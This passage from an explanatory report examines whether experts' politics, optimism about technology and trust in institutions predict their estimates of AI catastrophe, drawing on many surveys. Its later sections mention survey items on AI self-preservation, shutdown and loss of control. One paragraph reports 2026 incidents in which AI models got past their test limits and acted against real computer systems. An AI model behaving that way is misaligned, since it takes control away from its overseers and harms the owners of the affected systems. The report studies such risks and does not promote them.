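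Researchers are further left than the public, but they were less likely to call conscious AI more dangerous and less likely to want governments to regulate it now (41%, compared with 66%). This is evidence against being on the left as the main reason people fear AI, since researchers should then be more worried than the public. Politics may still matter among researchers, but something else about them, perhaps their knowledge of AI or their stake in it, has a bigger effect on these answers.

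### Conservative AI scientists see less risk to society

A larger survey did find a link between politics and perceived risk. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) reports a March and April 2022 survey of scientists at US institutions who had published AI research between 2010 and 2020. The analysis covered 2,199 people from computer science and other fields such as medicine and engineering. On a scale from 1 (liberal) to 5 (conservative), they rated themselves 2.6 on average for economic issues and 2.2 for social issues, so this sample also leaned left.

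Respondents then rated how likely AI was to have various effects, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). Bao's risk score was the average rating for four harms: worse inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty, and lost jobs. The benefit score covered the economy, national security, health, and the fight against terrorism.

More conservative scientists gave lower risk scores and higher benefit scores, after adjustment for traits such as age, gender, attitudes towards science and attention to news. Each step towards the conservative end of the social scale went with a risk score 0.12 points lower, and each step on the economic scale with one 0.07 points lower. A scientist at the conservative end of both scales would therefore score about

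4 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.07 = 0.76 points

lower than one at the liberal end of both. That is a modest difference on a seven-point scale, and few of these scientists were anywhere near the conservative end. Politics and two attitudes towards science together explained under 5% of the variation in risk scores.

Bao also sorted the scientists into five groups by their pattern of answers. The sceptical group, about a fifth of the sample, saw high risks and low to moderate benefits, and was the most liberal on both economic and social issues. The supportive group, which saw high benefits and lower risks, was the most conservative, though its averages were still slightly on the liberal side of the midpoint. The largest group, at 41%, saw high risks and high benefits.

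This is the best evidence that politics is related to experts' views of AI risk, but the choice of harms may have produced part of the link. Inequality and job losses are traditional concerns of the left, while national security and terrorism tend to matter more to conservatives. A list with different harms, such as the decline of religion or the loss of military advantage to China, might have weakened the link or even reversed it. Extinction would harm everyone, so there is less reason to expect the left and right to judge it differently. The survey also predates ChatGPT and the political arguments about AI that followed.

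### Alignment researchers and readers of forecasting blogs

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the politics of about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Around 55% called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four called themselves conservative. The rest held a wide variety of other views. On a questionnaire about moral values, the group valued compassion highly and tradition little, and its views on liberty varied widely.

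Nearly all of these people found the survey through a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety discuss their work. Alignment researchers who don't read it are probably missing from the sample, and they may have different politics. The key results don't break down catastrophe estimates by political position, and with only four conservatives, a comparison would have been almost meaningless. If individual estimates varied as much as in the AI Impacts survey, where the standard deviation was 23 percentage points, the margin of error on the difference between the averages of the four conservatives and the 69 progressives would be at least 23 points.

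Blog readers come in larger numbers, but most of them are not experts. Astral Codex Ten is a blog with many readers interested in forecasting and AI risk, and 5,975 people took part in its 2025 survey. *ACX Survey Results 2025* explains that the public data leave out some of the political questions. An informal analysis of the data, *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, gives the following figures:

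- On party affiliation, 65% chose the Democrats and 10% the Republicans. Another 22% chose something else, a category that includes libertarians and socialists.
- On existential risk from AI, 17% were extremely worried and 26% somewhat worried. Another 22% were neutral, and 35% were not very worried or not worried at all.

The analysis does not compare worry between the parties, but if both sets of percentages describe the same people, at most 43% of readers were both Democrats and worried. At least 22% were therefore Democrats who were neutral or unworried, about a third of all the Democrats. The true share is probably higher, since some of the worried readers must belong to other groups. The analyst, a self-described novice at programming with AI, relied heavily on AI-written code and advises readers to be suspicious of the results.

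Many LessWrong readers are libertarians. According to a prediction-market page, *What will be the most popular political affiliation*, libertarians were the largest group in the forum's 2022 survey, at 34%, ahead of liberals at 27%. In 2023, liberals led libertarians by 32% to 25%. These surveys are small and their format changed between the two years, so the reversal may not reflect a real shift. None of the accounts of superforecasters' estimates described earlier gives a political breakdown.

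### Whose cause is it?

Commentators disagree about whether fear of AI catastrophe is mainly a left-wing or a right-wing concern. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist and self-described conservative, argued in 2025 that most people in AI safety advocacy lean left and have neglected potential allies on the right. Berg and colleagues' survey found few conservatives, which supports his claim that most lean left.

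Even if most advocates lean left, that does not show that left-wing views make people more worried, because AI researchers in general lean left too. Among alignment researchers, 55% called themselves progressive, while 70% of AI authors placed themselves left of the midpoint. The questions were worded differently, so alignment researchers are not necessarily less left-wing than other AI researchers, but there is no sign that they are more so. Miller himself described most American AI developers as liberal atheists from the San Francisco Bay Area. If both the people building AI and the people warning about it are mostly liberal, their politics can't explain much of the disagreement between them.

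Other critics see AI safety as a product of libertarian or technocratic thinking. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace both the hope for superintelligent machines and the fear of them to the same movements. These include transhumanism, which aims to enhance humans through technology, and effective altruism, which tries to use evidence to do the most good. The many libertarians on LessWrong partly fit this account. But Gebru and Torres's argument is about where the ideas came from, and no one has published figures comparing libertarians' catastrophe estimates with those of social democrats.

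Miller mainly argues that AI risk should concern people of every party. In 2025 he told the National Conservatism conference in Washington that superintelligent AI would ruin education, work, marriage and religion, even if humanity survived it. He put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at well over 50%. He is only one person, but his example shows that a conservative can give a very high estimate.

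There is evidence from the public for this view as well:

- Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which a message supporting safety rules worked with conservatives and liberals of both sexes. The message began with current problems, such as job losses and harm to children, and only later turned to catastrophe.
- In Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, most Americans supported strong measures to regulate AI. The institute had already campaigned on one side of the issue, having repeatedly warned against preemption, which would stop states from making their own AI laws.
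- Clearer Thinking, in a study of the US public, found that political alignment did not predict people's overall concern about AI.

These findings concern support for regulation or general worry among people who were not AI experts. Conservatives and liberals could agree that AI companies need strict rules while giving very different probabilities of extinction.

### The right is divided

Some of the strongest opponents of AI safety advocacy are also on the right. Accelerationists want AI to be developed as fast as possible, and many of them dismiss the risk of extinction. Miller named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as part of a pro-AI lobby with influence in the Trump administration. He also complained that some accelerationists would welcome machines replacing humans. Such people might give a high probability of human extinction without considering it a catastrophe.

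Other conservatives have warned about AI. Republican senator Josh Hawley spoke about AI and unemployment at the same conference as Miller, and Miller discussed his talk on a programme run by former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The right includes people who want to speed up AI development, often for economic reasons, and people who fear what AI will do to work, family and faith.

A single left–right scale could hide this division. Suppose half of right-leaning experts put the chance of extinction at 1% and the other half at 19%, while every left-leaning expert puts it at 10%. Both sides would average 10%, and a regression on the left–right scale would show no relationship, even though estimates on the right varied widely with politics.

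Separate questions about economic and social issues would help to show whether social conservatives in AI are more worried than their colleagues. Bao asked both, and found that economic and social conservatism were each associated with lower perceived risk. This is some evidence that social conservatives are not more worried, at least about inequality, power, liberty and jobs in early 2022.

Any political gap might also come from differences in familiarity with AI safety research. Field, who surveyed 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with this research were the least concerned about catastrophe. If conservative researchers are less likely to have read it, perhaps because its authors and readers are mostly liberal, they would tend to give lower estimates even if their values had no direct effect. A survey would need to measure both politics and familiarity with AI safety to separate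 the two effects.

The sample for such a survey already exists. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered AI Impacts' extinction question with no deadline. If their politics matched Dreksler and colleagues' sample, about 918 were left of the midpoint and 213 right of it. The 95% margin on the gap between their mean estimates would be

1.96 × √(23²/918 + 23²/213) ≈ 3.4 percentage points.

One extra question about politics would usually have been enough to detect a five-point gap between left-leaning and right-leaning experts.

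## Do people who are optimistic about technology give lower figures?

No published survey has compared experts' optimism about technology in general with their estimates of AI catastrophe. Several surveys have asked how much good experts expect from AI, and the answers suggest that experts with high hopes for AI often also give a substantial probability of catastrophe.

### Three meanings of optimism

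Three different beliefs get called optimism in debates about AI:

- **Technology optimism** is a general expectation that new technology does more good than harm.
- **Optimism about AI's benefits** is the expectation that AI in particular will do a lot of good, for example by curing diseases or raising incomes.
- **A low catastrophe estimate** is a belief about the probability of one terrible outcome.

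Among people who love technology equally, some may think AI is overhyped and expect little benefit and almost no danger from it, while others may expect it either to eliminate most disease or to cause human extinction.

To measure technology optimism, researchers need questions that leave AI out. The World Values Survey asks how far people agree that science and technology are making life healthier, easier and more comfortable. This was a reasonable measure for decades, but many people now think of AI when they hear the word "technology". It would be safer to ask about vaccines, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and gene editing by name, before any question about AI.

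A measure of optimism cannot help to explain catastrophe estimates if it already reflects them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of the experts on the LEAP panel and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Anyone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone in that time has to give a negative answer, so a correlation between positive answers and lower catastrophe estimates would explain little.

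In the AI Impacts question about five long-run outcomes, the fixed total of 100% builds in some negative relation between the outcomes. Its size is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose all five probabilities vary equally across respondents, with variance v, and every pair has the same covariance c. The total never varies, so its variance is zero:

5v + 20c = 0, which gives c = −v/4.

The correlation between any two outcomes, including the best and the worst, is then −0.25, even if hope and fear are unrelated. In real answers some outcomes vary more than others, so the built-in correlation would be different. But a modest negative correlation between the best and worst outcomes would not show that optimism makes people less afraid.

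### Hope and fear in the same person

Two researchers could disagree greatly about extinction and still have the same expected score on the five-outcome question, on a scale from +2 (extremely good) to −2 (extremely bad). The table shows an invented example.

| Long-run effect | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 40% | 8% |
| On balance good | 20% | 44% |
| Neutral | 10% | 39% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 8% |
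| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 20% | 1% |
| **Expected score** | **+0.50** | **+0.50** |

Anna and Ben are equally optimistic by this measure, but Anna thinks the worst outcome is 20 times as likely as Ben does. Their tie also depends on how outcomes are scored. If extremely bad outcomes count as −10, Anna's expected score falls to −1.10 and Ben's only to +0.42. When a survey asks whether AI will be good or bad overall, respondents have to decide how heavily to weigh extinction, and readers can't tell from the answers what weight each one chose.

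Like Anna, many real researchers give weight to both the best and the worst outcomes. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 68.3% of respondents were "net optimists", who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48.4% gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. This group made up about 33% of all respondents, and more than half of the 57.8% who gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

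The same figures imply that about 78% of the other respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. Net optimists were less likely to do so, but the gap is partly due to how they are defined, because a high probability for the worst outcome makes it harder to qualify as a net optimist. Among net pessimists, 58.6% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Grace and colleagues report percentages like these but no correlation between respondents' probabilities for the best and worst outcomes.

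The regional comparison offers a little more evidence. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave an extremely good outcome a median probability of 15%, compared with 10% for those who studied in North America. Both groups gave an extremely bad outcome a median of 5%, but on the separate extinction question the median for those who studied in Asia was twice as high, so the more hopeful group was no less worried about extinction. Researchers in industry were also slightly more hopeful than academics (12.75% compared with 10%). Both gave the worst outcome a median of 5%, though equal medians can hide real differences.

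### Few researchers name extinction as their main worry

In the University College London survey, 54% of AI researchers saw more benefits than risks and only 9% saw more risks than benefits, which seems to show a much less worried profession. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who report the survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and collected answers between 20 June and 22 July 2024. The response rate is 4% based on the 4,260 replies they analysed, but they give it as 7.6% because they count everyone who started the survey.

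They also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into topics by hand. Malicious use came first, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Only 3.4%, or about 126 people, named existential risk. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this share was about the same in universities and companies.

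Some answers in other categories may also refer to catastrophe. Another 4.0% of respondents worried about aligning or controlling AI, 2.0% about superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6% about safety in general and 1.0% about humans losing their agency or sense of meaning. An answer could fall under up to three topics, so all of these together cover at most 12% of respondents.

O'Donovan and colleagues see the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the public debate. They also criticise the AI Impacts survey for asking researchers to act as forecasters, which they think hides the uncertainty and variety of scientists' views. One fair criticism is that a question about extinction prompts people to think of it. But asking only for the greatest worry leaves out lesser ones. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could easily name false information as their greatest worry.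 The 3.4% is therefore compatible with the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey, and neither figure can be converted into the other.

The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It didn't define the term, which usually means AI that matches humans across most mental tasks. About half of the researchers (51%) thought AGI was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who did not believe in AGI).

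Belief in powerful AI is therefore associated with both enthusiasm and fear, although the enthusiastic and the fearful may be different people. O'Donovan and colleagues say they tested whether optimism was related to researchers' worries, but they don't describe the result.

### AI as a tool or as an agent

Field looked at the beliefs behind these attitudes. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows each profession's average rating for six of the statements.

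| Statement | Agreed | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
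| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that AIs would have no goals of their own, that humans could switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was exaggerated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to try to preserve themselves, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

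These clusters are weaker than the phrase "two world views" suggests. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people also held beliefs from both clusters. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and often hears figures of 50% could reasonably do so.

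The tool view is not a measure of technology optimism either, because all the statements concern AI. Using it to predict catastrophe estimates would also be circular, since one of its defining beliefs is that the risks are overstated. Field's ratings measure agreement with the statements rather than the probability of catastrophe.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to optimism. AI safety researchers were the most worried group, but also the most confident that existing methods can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. They had more faith in the technology's power than people in industry did. There were only about ten of them, mostly from a Cambridge fellowship where Field worked, so their exact averages mean little.

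### Rapid progress raises both the benefits and the risk

The tenth wave of LEAP, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the results for slow and rapid AI progress. The next table shows two of these results alongside the catastrophe estimate from the ninth wave.

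| Median expert forecast | Recent level | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Chance that AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | – | 2% | 10% |

The median expert also expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI advanced rapidly, compared with about 2% a year in the past two decades. But the experts expected life satisfaction to stay at about 5.5 out of 10, however fast AI advances. Optimism about AI's benefits can therefore mean different things, depending on whether the benefit is health, money or happiness.

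If people disagree about the speed of progress, the most hopeful could also be the most worried. Suppose two forecasters accept all the medians in the table, but one thinks rapid progress is 80% likely and slow progress 20% likely, while the other thinks the reverse. The first therefore expects an average life expectancy of 93 years and gives a catastrophe estimate of 8.4%, while the second expects 87 years and gives 3.6%.

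This pattern holds across scenarios but may not hold across individual people. The institute's summaries of the two waves do not compare each person's forecast of benefits with the same person's forecast of catastrophe. The institute could make that comparison for anyone who answered both waves. The most informative version would use only the forecasts that assume rapid progress, so that disagreement about the speed of progress could not raise both numbers together. If people who expected a life expectancy of 110 still gave lower catastrophe estimates than people who expected 85, that would be evidence that people who are more hopeful about AI are also less afraid of it.

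A group that is more optimistic about AI overall can still give higher estimates for some harms. Superforecasters were more hopeful than experts about AI's overall effect, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's ninth wave they gave a higher median estimate for a smaller AI disaster.

### The worried group expected more growth

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a small 2023 study, looks in more detail at how general outlook relates to catastrophe estimates. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and members of the effective altruism community.

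The sceptics and the concerned group spent eight weeks reading, debating and making forecasts. The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

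The concerned participants thought very fast economic growth was more likely than the sceptics did, which would be surprising if they were simply pessimistic about technology. They gave a median chance of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year by 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. The lowest figure in the concerned group was 15% and the highest among the sceptics was 11.2%, so the two groups did not overlap.

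Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to broader differences in outlook. The sceptics tended to think that the world changes slowly, that new technology takes a long time to spread and that events rarely follow a theory with many steps. The concerned participants were more willing to trust such theories. They also pointed out that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. A person who is optimistic about technology could hold either set of views.

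The difference in pace is clear in the groups' longer-term forecasts. When asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The sceptics placed most of the danger much further in the future.

Fast growth would make some participants more worried about catastrophe and others less. Ten said growth above 15% would raise their catastrophe estimate, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. The eight included six of the 11 concerned participants. One argument for a lower estimate was that such growth would show that humans had found a way to control very powerful AI.

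The study cannot show how common this pattern is. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed with each other, and recruited the two sides from different communities, which exaggerates any contrast between them. The researchers also did not measure what participants thought of other technologies.

### Are high estimates a form of technophobia?

Technophobia is a general fear or dislike of new technology. If it explained high catastrophe estimates, the people who gave those estimates would probably expect little good from AI, want to stop it, and distrust other new technologies too.

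The surveys offer little support for the first two predictions. Most of the AI authors who gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance still thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. 4.8% chose "much slower", while 38.4% chose somewhat or much faster. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey wanted humanity to build AGI "eventually, but not soon".

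This evidence is weaker for people with very high estimates. About one in ten AI authors gave the worst outcome at least a 25% chance, and Grace and colleagues do not separately report this group's hopes or preferred speed of AI progress. Dislike of technology could be more common in this group.

The evidence on optimism about other technologies consists of individual cases. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called himself a techno-optimist in a 2023 essay but argued that AI needs special caution. He has put the chance of AI catastrophe at around 10%. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, but he has long supported human intelligence enhancement and cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them.

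These examples refute the claim that everyone with a high estimate dislikes technology. They don't show how technology optimists and pessimists compare on average, because famous people are a poor sample and some optimists, such as the accelerationists, clearly have low estimates.

Technology optimism might also have a strong influence on estimates but make little difference to the average, because a catastrophe estimate depends on both how likely powerful AI is and how dangerous it would be if it arrived. An enthusiast might think powerful AI 80% likely, with a 5% chance of catastrophe if it comes. A pessimist who doubts engineers' promises might think it 20% likely, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. Both would give an overall estimate of 4%, and a survey that collected only that number would show no difference between them.

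## Does trust in governments, companies and science lower the estimate?

An expert who expects companies to test their AI systems properly, and governments to step in when they don't, has a reason to give a lower catastrophe estimate than one who expects both to fail. Surveys show that experts have little confidence in many of the institutions involved, but there seems to be no published comparison between the estimates of more and less trusting experts.

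### How trust could change the number

One way to write a catastrophe estimate is as the product of two probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds a dangerous system) × P(institutions fail to stop the harm, if someone builds it)

Suppose Maria and Tom both think there is a 40% chance that someone builds a dangerous AI system this century, meaning one that would cause a catastrophe unless somebody prevented it. Maria thinks there is a 10% chance that institutions would then fail to prevent the catastrophe, and Tom thinks there is a 50% chance. Maria's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is therefore 4% and Tom's is 20%, and the fivefold gap comes entirely from their views of institutions.

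The same disagreement matters much less if both of them doubt that anyone will build a dangerous system.

| Chance that someone builds a dangerous system | Estimate if institutions fail 10% of the time | Estimate if institutions fail 50% of the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 20% | 16 points |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points |

Trust can therefore move an estimate by many percentage points only among people who take the technical danger seriously. In a sample of mostly sceptics, even a strong effect of trust would barely show in the averages. Comparing the logarithms of the estimates would make the effect easier to see, because the fivefold ratio is the same in both rows.

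The second probability also depends on how hard it is to control a superhuman system. A researcher can trust governments and AI companies and still believe that nobody knows how to do it. Trust can affect the first probability too, since a responsible company might decide not to build the system.

Small differences in trust can add up to a large difference in the estimate if a catastrophe would require several institutions to fail. Suppose a company's own tests, a national regulator and an international agreement each have a 50% chance of failing, independently. The chance that all three fail is 12.5%. If each has an 80% chance of failing, it is 51%, about four times as high. But real failures are unlikely to be independent. For example, a regulator that relies on a company's tests will miss whatever the company misses, and several national security practitioners told IST that the US government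 lacks the expertise to check what AI companies tell it.

The study of 24 AI risks by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland gives some idea of how much difference institutions could make. Noetel reports that if organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome over five years above 10% for 18 of the risks. If organisations and governments adopt "pragmatic mitigations", only five risks stay above 10%. The threshold for "catastrophic" was fairly low, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

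One of those five is AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons. The average estimate for it was 21.5% without new measures and above 10% with them, so the measures reduced it by slightly more than half at most. If two people accepted both averages, but one was certain that institutions would adopt the measures and the other was certain that they wouldn't, their estimates would differ by only about a factor of two. Trust would affect the estimates more for people who think stronger measures are possible and would work.

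### Forecasters' own reasons

Forecasters in the ninth wave of the LEAP panel estimated the chance of AI killing over a tenth of humanity and explained their answers in writing. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill that many people. Some expected smaller incidents to trigger protective rules first.

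This second argument relies heavily on institutions, because it assumes that a warning comes in time, that governments recognise it, and that they respond with effective rules. A forecaster who doubts any of these assumptions has less reason to be reassured by the prospect of a warning.

Experts can predict slow government action without distrusting institutions. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some experts who expected a later date argued that voluntary restraint by companies makes government action less necessary. They may trust institutions as much as those who expect an early restriction, but rely on companies to prevent harm.

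Rapid AI progress could also weaken institutions. The median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median expert forecast little change. Estimates of how likely institutions are to fail should therefore be based on the institutions of a world that already has very powerful AI, which may be worse than today's.

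These written answers show which arguments forecasters find relevant, but not whether people who trust institutions give lower estimates. The institute's summary doesn't give the number of forecasters who made each argument. Some forecasters may also have chosen an estimate first and looked for reasons afterwards.

### Experts' confidence in government and companies

In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of US-based AI experts, 53% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. These shares were slightly higher among the American public (62% and 59%), and in a later Pew poll covered by The Next Web (2026), the public's figure for government was 67%.

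Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The gap was smaller for confidence in government (56% and 48%).

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, academics and people in industry gave the same median probability for an extremely bad outcome. If distrust of companies strongly raised catastrophe estimates, academics should have given higher ones. This is some evidence against a large effect, but it is indirect because the two surveys reached different people.

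It is also unclear whether low confidence in regulation causes higher estimates. An expert might expect catastrophe because she distrusts regulators, or she might doubt them because she already thinks AI is too dangerous for anyone to regulate. Pew's question can't distinguish these explanations because it is specifically about AI regulation.

### Will institutions keep up?

A 2026 survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, found even more pessimism about institutions. It drew 362 responses, mostly from North America, and more of the respondents worked in international relations than in AI research. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that over 80% expected international AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035. On a scale where 100 means all major countries follow common, enforced rules,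 the median answer was 29.

In CFR's questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order*, only 5% of respondents thought that domestic institutions, such as courts and regulators, would be keeping pace with AI in 2035. This was probably about 12 people, since 237 respondents completed every section. The 5% is a forecast, so it is weak evidence of how far respondents trust institutions today. A respondent could also expect fragmented rules without distrusting institutions, for example by thinking that the EU, the US and China will each regulate AI competently but in incompatible ways.

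The survey is also relevant to the LEAP forecasters' argument about warnings. More than 70% of respondents thought that a serious AI accident would lead to more coherent governance, and only 9% expected it to have minimal effect. Brandt and Segal's shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, describes an accident as the most likely trigger for change. The questionnaire doesn't support that wording, because respondents rated the effect of each event separately and never chose the most likely trigger. Any gain in coherence could also be too small to prevent a catastrophe.

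### Low confidence without high extinction estimates

The IST survey is the most useful of these because it asked the same people about institutions and about catastrophe. Of its 111 respondents, 87% had worked or were working for the US government, so most were describing institutions they knew from the inside. Their confidence was low:

- Asked about the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% named the speed of response and 48% named legal and regulatory frameworks.
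- In a section on cybersecurity, none of the 42 respondents was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits. About half said it would depend entirely on how people had built and set up the system.
- They rated international coordination as the least effective way to reduce catastrophic risk. Testing and evaluation of AI models came first.

Despite this, most gave fairly low probabilities for the worst outcomes. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance of AI killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Evidently, people can have low confidence in institutions and still give a low extinction estimate.

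IST also asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% of respondents answered 10% or more. If the same people answered both questions, at least six in ten gave a chance of 10% or more to loss of control but a lower chance to the deaths of 10 million people. Many must think that AI could escape control without killing millions, perhaps because the system would be too weak or because people would contain it. The survey doesn't show which reason mattered more.

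IST compared each person's catastrophe estimate with the risk that person would accept, but not with their confidence in institutions. It could still make that comparison, but with 111 people, a correlation would have to be about 0.2 or stronger to be distinguishable from chance, and with the 42 who answered the cybersecurity questions, about 0.3 or stronger. The sample may also be unusually worried about AI, since IST recruited through professional networks and acknowledges that it probably attracted people who see AI as an important policy issue.

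All the 2026 surveys described here closed before late July, when a series of security incidents became public in which AI models had got past the limits of their tests and acted against real computer systems. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes one of the IST survey's designers on this point. IST lists the early official responses, including a congressional request for a briefing and an instruction from state attorneys general that OpenAI preserve its records. Someone who trusts institutions might see these responses as the first steps towards better rules, while a sceptic might see investigations taking the place of rules. The same incidents could therefore push their estimates further apart.

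### Trust in one institution says little about another

In a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers in September and October 2019, trust varied between institutions (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Respondents imagined that an organisation could strongly shape advanced AI, and rated how much they would trust it to act in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

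Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2 for trust, while the European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Researchers working in the US gave the American military 0.73, about half the US public's score of 1.56. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft were among the more trusted companies, and Facebook was the least trusted American company. The company ratings are now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI had only just begun to move away from being a non-profit at the time of the survey.

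Zhang and colleagues also found that researchers who took their first degree in China trusted both Chinese and Western technology companies more than those who studied in the US. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had studied in Asia gave higher extinction estimates than those who had studied in North America. The group that trusted companies more may therefore also have given higher estimates, the opposite of what we would expect if trust lowered them. This is weak evidence, because the surveys were four years apart, Asia is much larger than China, and a pattern between groups can disappear or reverse among the individuals within them.

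None of the four surveys provides a direct test:

| Survey | Closest question to a catastrophe estimate | Did the published trust results include a comparison with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2024 | Whether AI will cause major harm to humans within 20 years | No, the breakdowns are by gender, age and employer |
| CFR, 2026 | None | Impossible |
| IST, 2026 | Chance that AI kills over 10 million people before 2050, and chance of extinction within 50 years | No, although the same people answered both sets of questions |
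| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Forecasts of AI progress, in a separate part of the survey | No, the breakdowns are by respondents' background |

### What research on other hazards predicts

Psychologists have studied trust and perceived risk for decades, mostly among the public and for hazards such as nuclear power and gene technology. They have often found that people who trust those in charge of a hazard think it less risky, as Michael Siegrist did for gene technology. Most people can't inspect a reactor or a laboratory, so they judge the danger partly by how much they trust the people in charge.

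This suggests that trust should matter less to experts, who can assess more of the evidence themselves. Siegrist and George Cvetkovich tested the idea in 2000 by asking 91 students about 25 technologies and activities. Trust in the authorities was strongly correlated with perceived risk when the students knew little about a hazard, but not when they knew a lot. AI researchers understand the technology far better than the public does, but few are experts on regulation or international agreements, so they may still rely on general trust when they judge whether institutions would fail.

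Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In his research, bad news about a nuclear plant affected people's trust more than good news did. If the same is true of AI, one serious incident could undo the trust built by years of careful testing, and a survey's results could depend as much on when it was conducted as on who was sampled.

The direction of cause is also uncertain here. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon examined British attitudes to genetically modified food in 2005 and concluded that trust in regulators mostly reflected people's existing view of the food. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking AI experts how much they trust governments and companies on unrelated matters, such as drug safety or aviation, because the experts' views on AI are less likely to influence those answers.

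### When trust could raise the estimate

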